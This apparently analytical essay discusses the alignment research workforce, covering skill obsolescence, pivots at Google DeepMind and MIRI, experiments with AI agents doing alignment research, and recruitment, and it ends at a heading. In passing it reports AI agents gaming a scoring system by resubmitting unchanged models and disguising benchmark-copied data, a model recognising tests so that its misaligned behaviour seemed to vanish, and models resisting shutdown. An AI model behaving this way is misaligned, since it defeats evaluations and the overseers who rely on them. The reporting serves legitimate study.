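Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, studied what experience is worth in occupations whose required skills change quickly. They compared 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it was common in 2019 and had either not existed in 2007 or become at least 20 times more frequent. They counted it as obsolete if it was common in 2007 and had then disappeared or fallen to a fifth of its earlier frequency or less.

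In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in fields such as education and law. Senior people also needed new skills, since about 41% of computing and engineering advertisements asked for one, whether the job was entry-level or required 12 years of experience.

Old skills disappeared more slowly than new ones arrived. Only 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, even though advertisements across all occupations listed nine skills on average. The 50% annual loss assumed for technique in the example is therefore much faster than was typical in computing in those years. It could still be right for tools built around one generation of AI models.

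Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence:

earnings in year t = w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is the pay rate in a career, H is the skill a graduate brings from university, a is the amount she learns each year, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose w and H are both 1, so she starts out earning 1, and a is 0.2. By her sixth year she earns 1.55 if 5% of tasks change annually, but 0.66 if 20% do.

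The researchers tested the idea on census survey data from 2009 to 2017, covering graduates aged 23 to 50. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than graduates in other subjects early in their careers, and 33% more by age 50. Their own earnings still rose with experience throughout. Graduates in other subjects who took computing or engineering jobs saw their earnings advantage fall faster, from nearly 40% to 20% within a decade. But the advantage of computing and engineering graduates who worked in other occupations grew with age. This suggests that much of what they had learned stayed valuable, and that the advantage shrank mainly because computing and engineering jobs changed quickly.

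Able people also tended to leave these jobs. In a separate long-running survey, people who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to work in science, technology or engineering at 24, but no more likely to do so at 40. Deming and Noray suggest that fast learners gain more from jobs where their learning accumulates. If alignment is similar, some of its best researchers may eventually leave for fields that change more slowly, even if nobody offers them more money and they haven't changed their minds about AI risk.

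Wages are only a rough guide to the value of a skill. Horton and Tambe (2025), in *The death of a technical skill*, studied an online labour market after Steve Jobs announced that Apple would not support Adobe Flash, a popular set of tools for building internet applications. Demand for Flash developers collapsed, but developers left so quickly that supply shrank too, and Horton and Tambe found no evidence that pay fell. Younger developers with other skills to fall back on left fastest. Flash jobs had attracted developers partly because of the skills they would learn, and those skills now had little future. This mattered less to older developers, who had fewer working years left in which to use new skills.

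Researchers choosing an alignment topic face a decision similar to that of Flash developers. A fellow with a 40-year career ahead of her has good reason to abandon a fading method, but a senior researcher may reasonably keep using it. The comparison is loose, because Flash developers could see demand fall within months, while researchers may disagree for years about whether a method is failing.

### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

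Nobody seems to have directly measured how far alignment researchers' experience carries over to new problems. Hill and colleagues' method would be hard to apply, because much alignment research appears as blog posts that cite few journals. The best evidence comes from teams that changed subject and described the change themselves.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will match an idea a person can recognise.

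In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether autoencoder features helped with the practical task of detecting harmful user requests, including those that used a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) the detector had not seen before. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's internal numbers, was almost perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features handled familiar data but did distinctly worse on the new set. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

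The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and turned to other work, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. It kept the autoencoders for some jobs. For example, they had helped it notice that harmful and harmless prompts in its data were formatted differently, so a detector could have told them apart by formatting alone. Later results supported the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment in which the researchers knew the true features in advance, and three out of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them.

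By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the wider goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to problems it could make progress on with current models. Six of the eight people who signed the report on the failed test also signed the paper announcing this change, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, so most of them had changed subject without leaving. The paper argues that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to other problems.

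Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers partly suppressed that recognition by changing the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. They found the necessary change by comparing the model's activity on just two prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The researchers relied on their skill in working with a model's internals, which the three-part split would class as technique but which had stayed useful longer than the field's favourite tool.

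The team also drew on its experience designing experiments. Interpretability researchers often use activation patching, in which they copy internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. The team looked for small edits to the prompt that would change the behaviour when it investigated why some models resisted shutdown. It thought the two kinds of experiment used much the same reasoning, since both depend on ruling out other explanations.

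The team was judging its own skills and had an obvious interest in finding them useful. It did not compare its members with good machine learning researchers who had never done interpretability, and it acknowledged that researchers in other fields also take a scientific approach. The change was also fairly small, because the researchers kept their colleagues, their employer and their access to models. A fellowship graduate who knows one method and has no permanent job would find the same change harder.

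The wider field is moving more slowly, or at least less visibly. Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and reports that Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thinks the most ambitious vision for mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts the more practical kind of work at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. That estimate is loose, as the people it associates with the approach include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive.

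### MIRI's turn to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a much larger change in 2023, when it moved its main effort from technical research to policy and communication. MIRI (2024) explained that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, while governments seemed more open to regulation after the release of ChatGPT. Earlier, it had concentrated on building communities from about 2006 to 2012, then on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions, and between 2017 and 2020 mainly on alignment projects that needed much more engineering.

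When MIRI announced the latest change, one commenter asked whether people it had hired for their technical knowledge could do policy and outreach. Some of them could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher, wrote an article for TIME and gave a TED talk, and Nate Soares moved from chief executive to president and wrote essays on AI risk (Stewart, *April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). Peter Barnett, who had co-written a report arguing that training powerful AI would lead to catastrophe by default, joined a new technical governance team that planned to study the limits of companies' safety policies and advise governments. The team's first outputs included responses to government consultations (MIRI, *May 2024 Newsletter*, 2024).

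These researchers mainly reused their knowledge of the field's problems and their ability to explain them. MIRI hired new people for much of the other work, including its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, and Harlan Stewart, a former maths and programming instructor who had worked at the research group AI Impacts. By hiring, an organisation can change subject even if few of its existing staff do.

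The agent foundations researchers did not make the change. MIRI closed their team, and Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers, as MIRI announced that month. One of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that discussions about the team's future, followed by grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. By August he had been out of work for over a month and had no funding, but he was returning to the problems he thought most important.

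Demski's methods were mathematical and did not depend on any particular AI model, so his experience should have lost value slowly. The three-part formula would give him a high score even for a year when he had no salary. He lost his job because his employer no longer thought the work could succeed in time.

The change also took time from the people who stayed. A member of MIRI's communications team wrote, in reply to a forum post by Roko, that the work of changing direction was much of the reason MIRI had seemed quieter in 2024 than in 2023. Estimates based only on how fast each person's skills become outdated would leave out this delay, because it affected the organisation as a whole.

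### Research taste

Research taste is judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It draws on both general skill and knowledge of the field. If taste carries over well to new problems, a senior researcher should remain useful through several changes of method.

The DeepMind team's own history suggests that technically strong researchers do not always have good research judgement. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and later said it had made significant tactical errors in that work. It had hoped the method would make almost any of a model's internal activity readable, but in the first six months after the Anthropic paper that popularised the approach, it learned little about whether this was true. Its autoencoders scored better on how accurately they reproduced a model's activity, but the team did not know how accurate they had to be to be useful.

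The team has since turned what it learned into rules for other researchers. They should choose a measurable task where success would be real evidence of progress, and try the simplest methods before inventing new ones. If they follow their curiosity instead, they should set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then look for a task that can check their insight. If they can't find one, they should move on. A newcomer can learn these rules in an afternoon, but learning to recognise a good task probably takes longer.

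*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders to perform better than simpler methods, but several promising results disappeared once they tried hard to build a good simpler method for comparison. Their expertise in autoencoders may lose its value, but the habit of looking for a strong comparison will be useful on almost any later project.

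There seem to be no measurements of how long research taste takes to acquire. It must depend partly on how quickly researchers find out whether they chose well. A 12-week fellowship has room for six two-week explorations, enough to practise abandoning a weak idea. But it may take a year or more to learn whether a whole line of research deserved the effort, so even someone who changed direction every year would get only ten such lessons in a decade. A good mentor can pass on some of her own taste, but a fellow who has always worked on a question the mentor chose has had little chance to practise choosing.

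## Experiments with AI systems that do alignment research, and what they leave to people

AI systems are taking over parts of research, which could make an experienced researcher either more or less valuable. Suppose a project takes her 100 hours: 80 writing code and running experiments, and 20 choosing the question, designing the tests and judging the results. If AI systems can do the 80 hours of work without help, she can complete five projects in the time one used to take, while a colleague whose main strength is writing code loses most of his value. If AI systems can do the other 20 hours of work too, an employer has little reason to keep either of them.

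In 2026 several groups tested how much of alignment research agents can do. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser and a code editor.

### Agents that correct known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents known faults in language models to correct. Chen did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Kirchner is one of the researchers who moved to Anthropic from OpenAI. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) could already measure:

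| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it says in neutral conditions |
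| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it is using does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

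For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five then proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could read one another's results before trying again.

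The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 had therefore closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which rewards improvement on all of them. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 43%, while closing 90%, 90% and 0% gives 0%.

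The best-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up when another AI system wrote new conversations to provoke the failure.

Alongside these improvements, all ten reported methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Chen and colleagues had rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions, but their samples were too small to detect moderate damage.

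### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose training methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen's team then implemented and tested the ideas.

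The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Using the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding training. Each human idea cost up to $1,200.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see how their ideas performed or revise them in response. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. People submitted about four ideas per failure. On deception, the best human idea and the winning method were very similar. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. The human researcher had described the training settings as starting values to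 tune, but never had the chance to do so.

A second experiment removed that handicap. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas, which the agents could adjust or eventually abandon, and compared them with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Both sets reached similar scores. This is a worse result for experienced researchers than the first, because their ideas gave the agents no measurable advantage even with tuning.

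But both sets of agents had read the same survey of earlier research, much of it by people. When the team removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though this compares only two runs. Nearly all the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy built on an approach published in 2023. A researcher's published work can therefore keep helping agents after she leaves the field, so this benefit is not a reason to pay her to stay.

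### What people still did

People chose the ten failures and decided how to measure them. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers to check that it measured the right behaviour and that its answer key was correct. The choice of benchmarks mattered because agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find methods that worked more widely. People also designed the scoring, kept some test data out of the agents' reach and wrote the rules against cheating.

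AI monitors enforced most of those rules. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents tried to disguise training data that copied a benchmark. The true rate may be higher, since 2.4% includes only what the monitors noticed.

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. An agent can't improve a score for a failure nobody has thought to measure, so people who can recognise new failures should remain useful. But the team also proposes training a model to predict new failures and building a system that turns a few examples of a failure into a test. If those projects succeed, people will also have less of this work to do.

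Agents may also compete with the engineers who fill what MATS calls implementation roles. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The test covered only the ten failures, and the agent was trying to raise the same score the team used for the comparison. The released model also had to meet many other requirements.

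### Agents given open-ended questions

Results were much worse when agents had to decide what counted as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how a model that analyses tables of data could detect that new data differ from earlier data.

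Agents running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing for experiments. They reviewed the literature, did all the engineering, including repairs to faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

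The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. In the second paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work.

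The agents also used their time badly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. It made better use of real data but failed in most of the same ways, so the problem was not specific to one company's model.

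Two questions are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study and knew that an AI system had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though, because the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the results could differ.

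The same model, Opus 4.8, did well in one study and badly in the other. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Chen and colleagues gave the model a score to raise. For now, this suggests that automation makes researchers more valuable if they can turn a vague worry into something measurable or recognise that a project needs a new approach, and less valuable if they mainly improve results on existing tests. Research taste therefore matters more than it did, although AI reviewers can already do some of the judging.

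### How often agents need help at OpenAI

A company's internal figures give a better idea of everyday work than two research papers can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour.

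Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Some tasks also failed, so agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help. An AI system judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

The figures don't show how much expertise the interventions required. Supplying a missing password counts as one intervention, and so does noticing a flaw in an experiment. If most interventions were like supplying a password, a junior employee could handle them. OpenAI states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what agents write.

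OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. A fellow who finishes training in spring 2027 would have about a year before then to become useful in ways such a system is not. The date is only a company target, but OpenAI did meet its deadline for an AI research intern, by its own measurements.

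### Whether newcomers still gain experience

Researchers have usually learned to judge experiments by building and fixing them. If AI agents do that work, newcomers may reach senior roles without the experience that made earlier researchers good judges. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested a small version of this problem with programmers.

The researchers randomly assigned 52 people to two groups of 26. All of them knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. One group could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

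The group with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic's summary of the trial gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. But 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, and the summary's chart shows the average without AI as about 65%. The group with AI finished roughly two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

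The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person would need most when checking an agent's work.

Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Twelve people let it write the code or repeatedly asked it to fix problems, and the three patterns of use in this group had average scores between 24% and 39%. Another 12 asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scorers may simply have been more careful learners.

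The trial was about learning, but 29 of the 52 participants had been coding for at least seven years, and people at every level of experience scored lower on average with AI. The result may also apply to an experienced alignment researcher who has to learn a new technique after her old one fails. But the session took about an hour, and a quiz taken minutes after a task can't show what someone would know after a year on the job. Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with agents, which require fewer questions from the user.

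Two later studies found similar patterns in other settings. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Users with stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite international contests. The study could not show that AI caused the difference. It suggests that contests held without AI may select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

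None of these studies followed people learning to do alignment research. A fellowship could begin to study this by giving fellows a flawed experiment to diagnose without AI at the start and end of the programme. Mentors could also use the results to decide whether to change how fellows use agents.

Newcomers may also be getting less help from colleagues. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This saves experienced staff time, but junior researchers may lose a chance to see how those colleagues think.

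### The claim that many newcomers will never catch up

In a 2026 forum discussion about recruiting people to AI safety, one participant guessed, without a calculation, that perhaps half of those who start seriously studying or working on it in the next year would always be worse at research than the best AI systems. The participant expected AI to surpass top human experts around 2028 and would already give lower priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

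The experiment with human ideas gives this claim some support. People with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety did not improve the agents' results by suggesting a direction. Someone who starts in early 2027 would not have that much experience until mid-2029, and the agents will probably have improved by then.

But someone can lag behind AI systems in most research skills and still be useful. The authors who rejected the agents' papers could do so without writing code faster than Opus 4.8, because months of work on the same questions had prepared them to see that its conclusions did not follow from its experiments. A newcomer needs to become better than the agents at some necessary part of the work, and stay better for long enough to justify her training.

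One reply to the pessimistic view is that newcomers often become useful quickly. A participant answering a separate question about short timelines had seen many people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. The participant thought the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon was a stronger argument against programmes for high school students.

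Two of the studies described here seem to support this reply, since Chen and Shen each did their research as Anthropic fellows. But both had already published research, so they were not beginners. The past may also be a poor guide, because newcomers have often made themselves useful by writing code and running experiments, which agents can now do cheaply. A senior researcher with a few spare hours a week may soon get more research done by directing agents than by supervising a fellow. That would worsen the shortage of mentors even if nobody left the field.

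Another participant argued that AI models help newcomers catch up. The participant said that recruitment attracts very able people who already use AI to improve their skills, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute. A defender of the original claim agreed that five years weren't necessary, but expected people who knew too little about AI safety to end up managing agents, a job that another agent could soon do.

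The evidence supports this reply only in part. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), randomised studies consistently show that people perform better while using AI, which may be enough to let a newcomer contribute to a project. But in the Trio trial, even the people who used AI most thoughtfully learned only about as much as those without it. The highest scores with AI, averaging 86%, came from only two people. This is weak evidence that models speed up learning. People who rely on models to fill a gap in their skills will also find it harder to notice when the models are wrong.

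The third reply was that research was never the main source of newcomers' value. One participant believed that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most comes from helping others understand the risks and from tools that help governments and companies coordinate. The defender agreed that the original claim applied much less to policy and communications. Another person objected that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, and so have fewer chances to advance.

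The experiments cannot settle this, because they measured only technical work. Even if the reply is right, it is a weak argument for a technical fellowship, since 12 weeks of machine learning experiments are an indirect way to train a policy adviser. It is a better argument for not worrying when a graduate leaves research for government. If agents can soon do most of the research she would have done, she may be more useful explaining to officials which of the agents' results they can trust.

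## Surveys and records of trained researchers bringing in others

Researchers may contribute more to the field by recruiting or training others than by doing their own research. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal argues that many people now doing safety research or policy work would do more good by bringing others in. Bergal's team at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds fellowships, student groups, courses and events.

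### The multiplier argument

Bergal imagines someone who can spend a little spare time either on safety work or on persuading an equally talented friend to do safety work for the rest of the friend's career. If the persuasion succeeds, it nearly doubles that person's contribution. With 30-year careers and a full year spent on persuasion, the field gets 59 years of work instead of 30.

Bergal names two premises, one about how much good the recruiter's own work would have done and the other about how easily they can persuade equally able people. The gain from recruiting someone is also smaller if that person would have joined anyway, can't find a job or soon leaves.

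If 8.5% of people leave each year, a possible 30-year career yields about 11 years of safety work on average. A researcher who spends a year recruiting a friend then makes up for the lost work only if this raises the friend's chance of joining by at least 9 percentage points. With the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount on later research, the threshold rises to about 34 points. If persuasion takes a week instead of a year, the threshold is below one point even with the discount. The case for recruiting is therefore strong for a conversation or a weekend workshop, but much less certain for a researcher who gives up her own work to recruit full-time.

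Organisations can spread the cost of recruitment over many people. 80,000 Hours assumes that BlueDot's courses made each of its nearly 1,000 former students in safety jobs about 10% more likely to join the field. BlueDot, with seven staff, would then have added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% figure was chosen to be cautious, but nobody has measured the actual effect.

Bergal acknowledges that she has no rigorous way to compare recruiting with direct work. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, much of it to the kinds of programme she recommends, so she is assessing work that her team funds. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her he didn't know how many recent hires at safety organisations could found or help lead a good training organisation, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wanted researchers to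 spend more of their time on recruiting and training while continuing their research. Greenblatt's proposal is easier to defend because newcomers will need those researchers to supervise them.

### The Coefficient Giving surveys

Bergal's main evidence comes from two surveys by her team. The 2020 survey had 217 respondents, most of whom were involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the distant future and includes reducing AI risk. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the team mainly invited people whom it or its advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. On one measure, based on the largest influences each person reported, organisations received about 40% of the credit, direct contact with specific people 30%, books and other content 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%.

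The 30% for specific people is the closest either survey comes to measuring recruitment by individuals. By this measure, some of these people had as much influence as whole organisations. But the published figures don't show how many of them were trained researchers, and Rose warns that the result rests on a single measure.

In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them for the four most important influences on their current career path without offering a list, so answers could be as personal as "my partner". After the team sorted the answers into categories, 60% of respondents had named at least one programme or organisation the team funded.

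| Influence named in 2023 | People | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Effective altruism is a movement of people seeking the most effective ways to do good. Its student groups and conferences brought many people into AI safety, and their organisers often had no research training. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for recruitment by organisers, careers advisers and writers than for recruitment by trained alignment researchers.

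The figure for MATS is probably low for two reasons. The 2023 answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small. Kidd has also said that MATS tries to speed up people who are already heading for the field, because producing a researcher from scratch takes a long time and many drop out. A fellowship may therefore add a great deal to someone's skill without being the reason they chose the career.

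Bergal lists other weaknesses. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. Respondents may have thought of the team's grantees because the team was asking. Those who named an influence might have done the same thing without it.

The most serious problem is that the 2020 results are, in Rose's words, "primarily data about success stories", and the same applies to 2023. The 82 people who named a university group might be most of the students those groups persuaded, or a small fraction of them. Someone who joined a group, trained in machine learning and then took a pretraining job would probably not have received the survey.

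In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, a participant described helping MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020, hoping for a multiplier effect. The clearest change the recruiter saw was in someone who arrived uninterested in AI safety, decided by the end to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but a survey of people working in AI safety would have missed it.

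### Alumni as mentors and employers

Records of who trained whom would test compounding more directly. The best-documented chain begins with Evan Hubinger, who mentored Marius Hobbhahn at MATS in early 2023. Hobbhahn went on to found Apollo Research and recruited some of its first staff from among the other fellows. MATS now lists him as a mentor. He has said that Apollo would almost certainly not exist without the programme.

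There seems to be no public count of how many of MATS's roughly 100 current mentors are alumni, so outsiders can't tell whether Hobbhahn is typical. MATS would need a fairly small share of its graduates to become mentors. It now runs three cohorts a year of about 120 fellows each, or about 360 fellows a year. If the number of mentors had to grow by 25% a year and 8.5% of them stopped each year, MATS would need about 34 new mentors a year, fewer than one for every ten graduates. The actual share must be higher for now, because the alumni with enough experience come from the early, smaller cohorts.

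Fellows learn partly from each other. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 72% of respondents said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. The mentors who helped least were generally those with very little time. A programme can therefore train more fellows with the same mentors by bringing fellows together, though fellows can't easily correct a mistake they all share.

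Alumni also create jobs. MATS reports that around 10% of them have co-founded safety organisations or research teams. There are more than 30 of these, including Apollo, Timaeus and Simplex, but MATS doesn't say how many people they employ. If the average were five, they would provide about 150 jobs, slightly more than the whole technical field adds in a year. Some of these organisations build products, so their staff may not all do safety work.

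Hobbhahn also says that personal grants let him work on safety without worrying about his finances, and that charitable donors provided Apollo's starting capital. These funders therefore share the credit for Apollo with his mentor and MATS.

Other alumni help the field grow by organising programmes. Kidd did the MATS research programme under John Wentworth, sent an organiser a document on how to improve it, and was invited to join the team. He has co-led MATS since late 2022. Kidd has probably helped more people into alignment research than most researchers have, but a count of alumni in research jobs would not include his contribution.

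A critic in the same discussion argued that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate because recruits drift towards easier problems that don't matter, and accused MATS of dropping nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that the criticism referred to two mentors, that both did important work, and that MATS had acted on expert advice and feedback from fellows. The critic later praised how well MATS is run but still thought that most of the field was choosing the wrong problems. If that is right, mentors would probably pass their mistakes on to their students, and a headcount would still show growth.

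### Applications and working researchers

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) estimated that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to mentor 2.2-fold, while the number of working researchers grew 1.25-fold. If those rates lasted five years, fellowship applications would grow 19-fold but the number of researchers only threefold. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

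The 1.25-fold figure is close to the published estimates of the field's growth, but the two may not be independent, because Kidd shared data on safety organisations for *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*.

Application counts also overstate the number of new people. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 567 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, leaving 1,633 newcomers. Many will also have applied to other fellowships. A rising number of repeat applicants could make interest seem to grow faster than it does, but would probably not explain the whole gap between 80% and 25% a year.

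The rise in mentor applications is more surprising, given the reported shortage of supervisors. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for its winter 2026 programme. Many people are evidently willing to supervise a fellow for 12 weeks. MATS may have rejected some because they weren't good enough and others because it lacked places. Employers also need people who can manage permanent staff for years, which is a larger commitment.

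### What holds newcomers back

The main problem described in the 2026 reports on talent needs is a shortage of senior supervisors. According to MATS's interviews with employers, this shortage leads technical organisations to wait for candidates who need little supervision, which makes it hard for newcomers to get the experience that would qualify them. A few large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal limits on headcount restricted their hiring.

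AI may make entry harder still. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers get much more from AI coding tools than junior ones, because they notice when the code is badly designed. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with research judgement.

Managers and organisers are scarce as well. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that around 300 fellows will train for non-research work in 2026, and about 2,000 for research. The policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the programme. Experienced researchers often manage because nobody else can, which leaves them less time for research.

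Kidd considers training programmes and founders the main constraints, but some readers of his essay disagreed. One said that anyone who only wanted a larger field could work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb a lot of talent, though this reader thought the consequences might be bad. Another warned that founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor, and struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without a highly experienced co-founder. If new organisations do need such co-founders, they draw on the same small group of senior people who are needed as supervisors.

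Money seems to be a smaller constraint for the organisations MATS interviewed, but its sample would exclude projects that never began for lack of funding. Kidd complains that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. One commenter on Bergal's essay expected donations from Anthropic's staff to make money much easier to find, leaving a shortage of good people and projects as the main limit. That is plausible for technical research, because a grant can fund a new post sooner than it can produce someone able to supervise it.

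### Growth from inside and outside the field

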